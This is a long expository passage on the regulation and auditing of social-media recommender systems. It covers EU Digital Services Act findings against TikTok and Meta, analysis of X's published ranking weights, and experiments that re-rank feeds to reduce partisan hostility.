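The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings, which are formal accusations, concerning the assumptions about users built into recommenders. Before the Commission can issue a final decision, the company may examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. A final decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

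The first finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), came on 6 February and concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The assumption at issue was that people who keep scrolling are getting what they want. The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which resembles the impulsive system 1 in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. It based its view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction.

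According to the Commission, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Night-time use is the stronger evidence, because lost sleep harms teenagers whatever they prefer. Frequent opening is harder to interpret, because the user may value the app or may have formed a habit.

The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The legal researcher Cecilia Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more after this stage.

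In its second finding, on 10 July, the Commission made nearly the same case against Meta. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it accused the company of disregarding what it knew about minors' use at night and of not considering how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission relied on the same kinds of evidence as in the TikTok case and also cited a study of Instagram's safety tools for young people, according to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds*. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University had found that 66% of the tools either didn't work or were too hard for young people to find.

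The Commission addressed the ranking objective directly by asking Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It did not say what the recommender should be oriented towards instead. When the Commission announced the finding, Meta still had the right to reply, and a separate inquiry into whether the two platforms draw minors into "rabbit holes" was continuing.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

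The preliminary finding of 6 November covered the ranking in more detail. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, the European Commission objected that the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it they get, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok's system treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also said the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

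Suppose a feed ranks videos by expected viewing time in seconds, minus a penalty if the user has pressed "not interested" on similar ones. Somebody has to decide how many seconds of viewing one press should outweigh. A user has pressed the button on a weight-loss video, and the feed is now ranking a similar one, with an expected viewing time of 40 seconds, against a cookery video with 25. With a penalty of 10, the weight-loss video still ranks first, by 30 to 25. With a penalty of 18, the cookery video ranks first, by 25 to 22. But if the user lingers over another weight-loss video and the prediction rises to 45, the weight-loss video ranks first again, by 27 to 25.

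Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes the evidence. Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend, because their argument was that harmless-looking videos can do damage through repetition. They concluded that TikTok's measures to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. Amnesty International had reached similar conclusions in two earlier studies of children's feeds, according to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

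One official told reporters that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This supports the view that black-box access is enough, although the investigators also had internal documents. The investigators kept their methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for the tests, but this also prevents other researchers from repeating them.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The case was still at the preliminary stage in November. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company. One of the earlier cases, about advertising,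 ended in December 2025 with binding commitments.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. In September it had also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children.

Removing viewing time would take away the signal in which compulsion is most easily mistaken for interest. Other engagement signals would remain, including likes, comments and shares, and a company could give them more weight. Much of the Commission's proposed remedy relies on users' stated preferences, although its legal argument is about wellbeing, and the two can conflict. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for weight-loss videos, and a feed that showed them would satisfy the request at the expense of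 the teenager's wellbeing.

### Can a regulator demand a less engaging feed?

Critics question whether the Act gives the Commission this much power over design. After the February finding, Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, argued that the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app (Lexology, *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and interpreted the decision as mainly strategic and symbolic.

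The objection has some force, because being attractive isn't a harm, and most things that people enjoy hold their attention. Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess and reduce risks, but set no maximum level of engagement. The Commission's best answer is that it objects to specific failures, such as ignoring data on night-time use or offering a button that soon stops working. A company could correct those without making its app dull. This answer is weaker when the Commission asks for a recommender to be less oriented towards engagement in general, because that request needs evidence that the engagement objective itself causes the harm.

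Dittmer thinks the Commission should go further and adopt binding design rules instead of quick fixes. Companies would then know in advance what they may not do. But the rules would also write one view of what is good for users into law, where it would be harder to revise than a ranking weight.

### What the risk reports and audits examine

TikTok had itself identified some of the problems that the Commission raised. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) covers the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may affect their wellbeing even if each one follows the rules. TikTok calls such videos "Concentrated Content".

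The assessment then becomes much less specific. TikTok groups concentrated content with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", and rates the category as a whole. It rates severity medium-high and probability likely, which makes the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell how much of that rating comes from the recommender, or whether the risk is higher for a 14-year-old than for an adult. TikTok also gives little information about what users see after a first video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

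TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company says it adjusts its "risk tolerance" as new information comes in, but it doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, which is the value judgement an auditor would most want to see.

A more basic flaw is that the evidence for the lower rating includes figures for removed videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, while dispersion deals with videos that follow the rules. TikTok could double its removals without making a teenager's feed any less repetitive. Isola also objects that TikTok measures how many people adopt its user tools, not how the tools change their feeds.

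TikTok may have had better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review showing that TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group, who didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing their feeds with everyone else's would show directly whether the changes worked. One member of the group, a 16-year-old boy, died by suicide in February 2022 after his feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide, although this doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him.

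Article 37 requires an independent auditor to judge whether a company has met its duties, including the duty to assess risks. Meßmer and Degeling predicted in 2023 that auditors would mainly check whether a company had carried out and documented a risk assessment, not whether its methods were valid. The Commission found TikTok's 2025 assessment inadequate, although the company had named the risk, rated it, listed its safeguards and published the result. An audit of the kind Meßmer and Degeling predicted could have passed that assessment.

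This supports the prediction only indirectly, because Isola's criticisms apply to TikTok's own assessment and not to the independent audit of it. The Act also doesn't confine auditors to paperwork. It requires platforms to assess risks diligently and take effective measures, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a measure is effective without testing it. For TikTok, a thorough auditor would report how many similar videos the feed may show in a row, compare users with and without dispersion, and report what happens to both groups when the weight on viewing time changes. An audit without such figures covers the company's procedures but not its ranking objective.

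Procedural checks still have some value. The Commission used the companies' risk assessments as evidence in its findings on addictive design. It could accuse TikTok and Meta of disregarding night-time use partly because the law required them to record what they had considered. But a company that expects its assessment to be used as evidence against it has a reason to write a vague one.

### Australia's chronological default

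*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Australia's government was going ahead with a plan to make feeds chronological by default, with algorithmic ranking only for people who opted in. This remedy doesn't depend on anyone assessing the ranking. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act also gives users an alternative to the personalised feed, but it lets platforms keep the personalised feed as the default.

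Meta and other companies object that users say they prefer unranked feeds but then use them less. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling may be good for people, even if it is bad for companies that earn money from it. The drop in use doesn't show whether people lost anything they valued. How well ranking serves users may also vary by subject, as it did on Twitter, where it served them worst on politics.

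A chronological feed also works best on a service where people choose whom to follow. Meßmer and Degeling describe a shift, led by TikTok, from feeds based on people's connections to feeds based on their inferred interests, which they say leaves users less able to change what they see by unfollowing accounts or choosing chronological order. On such a service, a chronological feed of followed accounts could be nearly empty for someone who follows few people, and a chronological feed of everything would be useless. Many users might therefore opt back in to the previous ranking on the first day, with its weights unchanged.

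## Reading published ranking code, 2022–2026

The European Commission can demand a platform's internal documents, but most outsiders have to work with what companies choose to publish. YouTube publishes technical papers, and X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking code since 2023, sometimes with the weights.

### YouTube through its papers

Rieder and colleagues used YouTube as their example in developing a way to study the values in a system whose owner discloses little. Another researcher had observed a smaller recommender company from the inside, but YouTube was hardly open to that. They therefore adapted a method called encircling from security studies, where secrecy is common. Researchers collect whatever material they can get and work inwards through three layers. The outermost is ambient technical knowledge, which engineers throughout the field share. Next are local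 design conditions, the circumstances in which one company builds its system. The innermost is materialised values, the judgements built into the system.

YouTube's papers contain examples of each layer. Its engineers test models on what viewers did in the past, as most of the field does. In 2016 they explained that they trained on completed views because they had so many of them, which is a local condition. The decision to leave active responses out of the Shorts score is a materialised value.

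Papers like these are good evidence of what a company measured and of the reasons it was willing to publish, but weaker evidence of what it considered and rejected. Rieder and colleagues treat the choice of what to disclose as a finding. YouTube's engineers report changes in a satisfaction metric to a hundredth of a per cent but do not identify most of their secondary objectives. This suggests that the company considers those objectives sensitive, but does not show whether it is worried about competitors, spammers or critics. Some of a system's values also emerge from how people and the system respond to each other, so its designers could not have written them down beforehand.

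### Four releases of X's code

Twitter published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that the code did not include the weights. Twitter changed them so often that it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the code contained a placeholder of 0.0 for a typical weight, with a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000. A reader who had only the code could not tell whether Twitter rewarded replies or penalised them.

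Twitter revised the separate file almost at once. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reported that the first version valued a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The two versions are easy to confuse because a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first and 27 likes in the second. Musk also promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today reports that X did not.

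X released the code of a new system in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August.

| Release | What X published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code, code for training the models and, separately, the weights | Trained models, training data, and training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts |
| January 2026 | Code for a new ranking system | Weights, trained model and training data |
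| May 2026 | A small trained model, a program for running it, content classifiers and code for placing advertisements | Weights and thresholds |
| August 2026 | Weights, filters and detailed settings | Training data |

In January, X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave only a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk had promised a new version every four weeks, but the May update came almost four months later. It added more than 18,000 lines, according to Bessi (2026), in *xAI*. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* noted that the update still left out the weights.

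The 2023 model predicted users' actions from several thousand features, measurements that engineers had chosen to describe the user, the author and the tweet. The 2026 model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to or shared and estimates how likely that user is to act on a new one. In its notes to the May release, X (2026) wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

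Some judgements are harder to find as a result. In 2023, Narayanan could see in the code that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. If a transformer learns from past behaviour to favour the same accounts, no line of code shows it. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the transformer version less transparent than it first appears, largely for this reason.

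X's 2023 system and its new one both use a weighted sum of predicted probabilities. One researcher incorrectly told Engadget that the 2023 system had counted real likes and shares instead.

The August release, which made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, finally included the new weights. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them in full. Likes and reposts kept their weights of 0.5 and 1.0, while the reply weight was 5.0. For the earlier example of the holiday photograph and the parking complaint, the successive reply weights give these scores:

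| Reply weight | Photograph | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 27, first file of 2023 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 13.5, revised file of 2023 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 5.0, August 2026 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

X cut the weight on replies by more than 80%, but the complaint still ranks first. It would lose first place only if the weight fell below 1.5.

### What happens after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes several adjustments that the published code makes to the sum. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and none keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. X may have removed most of its hand-made rules, but these still reflect opinions about how much variety people want and how much they care about strangers.

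X also adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, for an original post when the user and the poster follow each other. If the photograph comes from such a person and the parking complaint from a stranger, the photograph scores 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25. The complaint scores 0.17 × 0.75, or about 0.13, so this rule reverses the order that the basic weights produce.

This rule also lets outsiders check an executive's statement. Bier, X's former head of product, had said that X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends. In the August code, X instead adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Unless he was describing another version, the increase was much smaller than he said.

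### Why a weight of 20 can matter less than a weight of 0.5

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the corresponding action. After the August release, a claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. This wrongly treats the weights as points for actions people have already taken on a post. The table uses the August weights with invented probabilities.

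| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 |
| Reply | 5.0 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Copying the link | 20.0 | 0.1% | +0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234.0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

Copying the link has the largest positive weight but makes the smallest positive contribution to the score. According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Rare actions need large weights to have much influence. If the probability of copying the link varies between 0 and 0.2% from post to post, it can change a score by at most 0.001 with a weight of 0.5, but by up to 0.04 with a weight of 20, which can change a post's rank.

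X weights a copied link 40 times as heavily as a like, but an auditor can't tell from the weight alone how much X values a copied link. Suppose X set the weight by multiplying the value of a copied link, compared with a like, by how many times rarer it is. X would then value a copied link at four likes if copying is ten times rarer than liking, but at only 0.8 of a like if it is fifty times rarer. To separate value from rarity, the auditor would need to know how often people take each action.

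But X's reasons don't affect the order of the feed. One expected copied link per thousand viewers adds as much to a post's score as 40 expected likes per thousand. The system ranks posts using that ratio even if nobody at X believes a copied link is worth 40 likes, so the auditor can fairly ask X to defend the ratio.

The 2026 formula also rewards time spent looking at a post. Narayanan had been glad to find no such reward in 2023, having argued that ranking by such involuntary signals promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at. The August weight is only 0.004 per second, but if we take the published numbers at face value, an extra 12.5 seconds of expected viewing adds 0.05 to a post's score, as much as a 10% probability of a like.

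### The changing price of "not interested"

X kept changing the weights after August. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a December 2026 thread, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude traces the weight on a predicted "not interested" response.

| Date in 2026 | Weight | Change in size |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | +10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | +10% |
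| Early November | −53.07 | +1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | +5% |

Several readers of the code, including one quoted by Social Media Today, agree on the August figure. The later figures come only from the thread, but they can be checked against the repository's commit history, which dates each change to the files. If the later figures are correct, the two increases of exactly 10% look more like manual adjustments than the output of a search algorithm, though this is not proof.

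The penalty grew by 29% in four months, from 43.2 to 55.72, but whether X appears to have become stricter about posts that people don't want depends on which weight the penalty is compared with. The thread gives the weight on a like as 0.708, up from 0.5 in August, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. The weight on copying a link stayed at 20, so the penalty rose from about 2.2 copied links to 2.8.

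Whether X became stricter therefore depends on what else people do with a post. For example, two posts might each have a 0.2% probability of "not interested", while the first has a 20% probability of a like and the second a 0.5% probability of a copied link. With the August weights, both scored 0.100 − 0.086 = 0.014. With the December weights, the penalty was larger for both, but the first post's score rose to 0.142 − 0.111, or about 0.03, while the second's fell to 0.100 − 0.111, or about −0.01.

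The model may have changed as well. If a retrained model gave lower probabilities of "not interested" for the same posts, X would need a larger weight to keep the penalty the same. YouTube's automatic weights change for similar reasons while its standards stay the same. An auditor would need the average prediction on each date to tell whether X had changed its policy or only maintained it.

### Changing the sum instead of the weights

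Li and Gao used the published code to test whether different weights would reduce exposure to unreliable news. They rebuilt a small version of the 2023 ranking model and trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election. They then simulated the spread of 2,500 tweets that linked to low-credibility websites and 2,500 that linked to mainstream news.

They suspected that adding the terms was the problem, because quick reactions such as likes and retweets can then make up for a lack of replies and quotes, which take more effort. Among tweets with the same total engagement, low-credibility tweets did draw proportionally fewer replies, which averaged 33% of their replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46% for other tweets.

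New weights made little difference in Li and Gao's model. With X's August 2026 weights, low-credibility tweets gained an average of 0.8 exposures relative to other tweets, with a standard error of 0.71, so the effect could easily be zero. The researchers also tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and about three quarters of them helped low-credibility tweets. Removing likes and retweets from the formula had only 7% of the effect of their own solution.

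That solution multiplies the sum by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/s))

T is the part of the sum that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. When T equals θ, the gate is 0.5 and the post keeps half its score. In a simulation where the median tweet received about 100 exposures, low-credibility tweets lost 37.8 exposures relative to the others with θ = 1 and s = 0.5.

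This overstates the practical effect, because the simulation rescales every score around the median tweet. With total exposure held fixed, the share going to low-credibility tweets fell by 5.0% and the share going to mainstream news rose by 3.9%, which implies that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to about 42% of all exposure. Li and Gao say that the gate narrows a gap between the two groups, but low-credibility tweets already had the smaller share, so the gate widened the gap in exposure.

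The gate also contains the value assumption that replies and quotes are thoughtful. With the 2023 weights, the parking complaint scores 2.3 times as much as the holiday photograph, and adding the gate raises this to about 3.6 times because more people are expected to reply to the complaint. If the replies are angry, the gate increases the reward for provoking them, which is the effect Bier blamed for ragebait on X.

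The gate doesn't detect false claims either. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and found that the gate moved misleading tweets down slightly less than the rest. They got a similar result with 851 tweets that X's users had flagged with fact-checking notes.

Low-credibility tweets in the simulation received 37% as much exposure as the others on average, close to the 33% recorded on X, which is some evidence that the simulation is realistic. But the rebuilt model used 18 features instead of several thousand and predicted only four actions. The researchers had to invent the weight on quotes, and they left out negative feedback. The simulation also assumes that users don't change their habits, publishers don't change what they write, and nobody retrains the model. The test of the August weights covers neither X's current transformer nor its bonus for friends. The study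 is fairly good evidence that the form of a formula can matter more than its weights, but weak evidence of what the gate would do on X, which only a live experiment could show.

### Does X run the code it published?

Amnesty International used X's published code in *UK* (2025) to examine the racist riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker had spread widely on X. Amnesty concluded that X's design favours posts that provoke strong reactions, and that it played a central role in spreading the claims.

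The code supports the first conclusion better than the second. The formula gave a high weight to predicted replies, whether friendly or angry. Readers can't tell from the code how much of a particular post's reach came from the ranking and how much from its author's large following. Twitter had also published the code 16 months before the riots, so readers had to assume that X was still using it.

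On 15 July 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish all of X's code "with no exceptions" after a security review, and X was to invite outsiders to confirm that it matched the code on its servers (The News International, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'*, 2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Ten days after his promise, Musk said that the release and a third-party audit would come in August. X had not then named any auditors or described a procedure (the Chinese technology site IT之家, *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”*, 2026). The August release covered the ranking and filtering systems, and no outside audit appears to have followed by early December.

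In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and its code includes a rule that excludes predicted replies to these posts from their ranking. If in force, the rule would change what X assumes about replies. But *X AI Algorithm Update* reports that the last switch controlling the rule is missing from the public code. It describes the rule as probably in force, though no one outside X can confirm this from the repository.

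An auditor with access to X's servers could test whether the published code produces the order X displays. The auditor would take a random sample of requests for the feed, save the model's predictions and the displayed order, recompute the order from the published code and weights, and count the differences. Users can check much less. X's "Under the Hood" page lets people who post regularly download a file of the labels applied to their accounts and posts, but they have to trust X to produce the file correctly.

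Even if published code exactly matches the code in use, it leaves out the training data. Twitter withheld its training data and trained models in 2023 because releasing them would violate users' privacy. Narayanan argues that the data matter much more than the code. Models trained on the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than models trained on different data by the same method. If people on X mostly reply to quarrel, a reply weight of 5.0 will move up posts that start quarrels. On a site where people mostly reply to congratulate each other, the same code and weight would favour good news.

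## Re-ranking feeds by chosen values, 2023–2026

Even a full copy of X's code and training data would not show how its ranking affects users. If someone sees many hostile posts and dislikes the other party, the posts may have caused the dislike, or the ranking may have selected them because the person already felt that way. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave other users' feeds unchanged, and compare the groups.

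A re-ranking experiment tests a value assumption more directly than observation can. For example, a formula that rewards replies regardless of tone rests on the assumption that hostile posts do readers no harm worth counting. Researchers can test this by moving only those posts down the feed and measuring whether readers feel better, think better of their opponents or stop visiting.

### Changing a feed from outside

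Outsiders can now run these tests without a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, explains how to do it with a browser extension that volunteers install. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the incoming list of posts and sends it to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post. The server then reorders the posts, and the browser displays them in X's usual design. The extension can also insert posts or survey questions.

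The control group's posts take the same detour but return in their original order, so any delay affects both groups. The method works on computers but not in phone apps, and it can rearrange only the few dozen posts the platform has just sent, plus any the researchers add.

In an earlier experiment on comments under news articles, *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that ranking constructive and curious comments higher made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

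### Fewer hostile posts on X

In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility people saw on X. They described the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the other party.

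The researchers had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to mix with them, opposition to working with them, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, distrust of people in general, and rejection of facts that favour the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

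For one treatment group, the server moved each hostile post down by a number of places equal to its position × the number of attitudes it expressed × 10. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes therefore dropped 150 places, where participants were unlikely to see it. For another group, the server inserted extra hostile posts, taken from the feeds of participants with the same politics. Each group had its own control group. The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

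The table shows the differences from the control groups, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

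Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The two treatments had effects of similar size in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by chance. The effects on mood were brief, however, since the final survey found no significant difference in any emotion.

The study also offers evidence on whether showing hostile posts is good for business. They attracted no more engagement than other political posts, and removing most of them from view had no significant effect on visits, time on the site, likes or reposts. The researchers conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't rule out a large one. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they viewed, against 0.74% in their control group, and those who saw more reposted 1.07%, against 0.52% in theirs. Repost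 rates vary so much between people that these differences may be noise, but a company would want a bigger test before relying on these results.

The threshold of four attitudes is itself a value judgement. A post that calls for violence against the other party but expresses none of the other attitudes scores one, so the server leaves it where it is. The server moves a post far down the feed if it expresses four milder attitudes, such as rudeness, distrust, unwillingness to mix with the other party and dismissal of inconvenient facts.

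### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between people. A panel of academic judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 Americans who had kept the extension for at least a week. The last column of the table gives the effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

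| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a well-known liberal doubting immigration | Not significant |
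| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added reports from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. The experiment on X, by contrast, measured only feelings about the other party. Part of the narrowing here came from people cooling towards their own party, which counts as an improvement on the index, though party members might not see it as one.

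The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, which the researchers measured by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The experiment may have missed a small effect, so it doesn't show that the feeds were equally good for people. Still, nobody can defend these rankings on the ground that they made users happier.

Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that asked about meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and content that was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this difference. Both added posts from strangers to the feed, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that users may have valued. Add News was designed to inform readers, but its users knew no more about the news than the control group, although they did become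 less partisan.

Time spent on the platforms hardly changed. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, outsiders should not have been able to increase it by promoting compassionate posts. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform may be able to improve its social effects without losing business.

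The main result warrants caution. The study had ten primary outcomes, and ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which tried chronological feeds, removed reshares or showed fewer like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation, but they did not sort posts by how hostile or constructive they were. The two experiments that did sort posts this way both reduced polarisation. In the Challenge, the two rankings with significant effects also had the clearest change in content, as one removed outrage from the top of the feed and the other added edited news. On balance, the effect is probably real and small.

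### A slider for each value

In both of these experiments, researchers decided which posts deserved a higher place. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* hands that decision to the user. A language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, and the user moves a slider for each value between −1 ("show me less") and 1 ("show me more"). The score is

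score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v is the post's rating on a value and w is the user's weight for that value. The formula has the same form as a platform's ranking formula, with value ratings in place of predicted clicks and replies.

Suppose the model rates the holiday photograph from the earlier examples 5 for pleasure and 3 for caring, and the parking complaint 5 for respect for rules. One user weights caring at 1, rules at 0.5 and pleasure at 0.25. The photograph scores 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 and the complaint 2.5. Another user weights rules at 1, caring at 0.5 and pleasure at −0.5. The photograph now scores 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and the complaint 5, and neither ranking uses the reply rate.

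The first of two experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a single value. The researchers gave 141 American users of X a 57-question survey to find their most important values. They then showed each person two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by one of those values, and asked which contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were correct 90% of the time for caring, but only 47% for avoiding upset to others, which is no better than chance.

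In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, others up to five, and others all 19. Those who had moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had moved more. Some people with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while some with fewer wanted more.

Most of the 47 people who could use every slider set weights that roughly matched their survey answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Their feeds gained most in values concerned with other people and nature, followed by openness to change, and gained much less in status, wealth, tradition and security. In X's own order, the feeds had mostly contained posts expressing pleasure and novelty. This is consistent with the audit that found X amplifying tradition and security, because a ranking can boost a value that is still rare in the feed.

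The order people chose was almost unrelated to X's, with a rank correlation of 0.06. This is not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that current rankings fail to reflect what users want, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the new feed to the old one, or would still be using it a month later. The experiments show that people can state their values in this form and see some effect, which is a necessary first step.

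The scoring rule also favours posts that express values. A post that expresses none scores zero, so a bus timetable or a silly joke ranks below almost anything earnest, and the value-ranked feeds did contain more of nearly every value. A post that mocks caring gets the same zero for caring as the timetable. A user who sets the caring slider to 1 therefore promotes kind posts but cannot use that slider to push cruel posts below neutral ones.

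### A value written as an instruction

A company could describe the feed it wants and let a language model order the posts, instead of scoring posts and adding up the scores. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* tested this on the recorded YouTube viewing of 97 Americans. Three models each reordered 30 of YouTube's suggestions under two instructions. The first was to match the viewer's recent history. The second was to do that while also making topics and politics more varied and ranking conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

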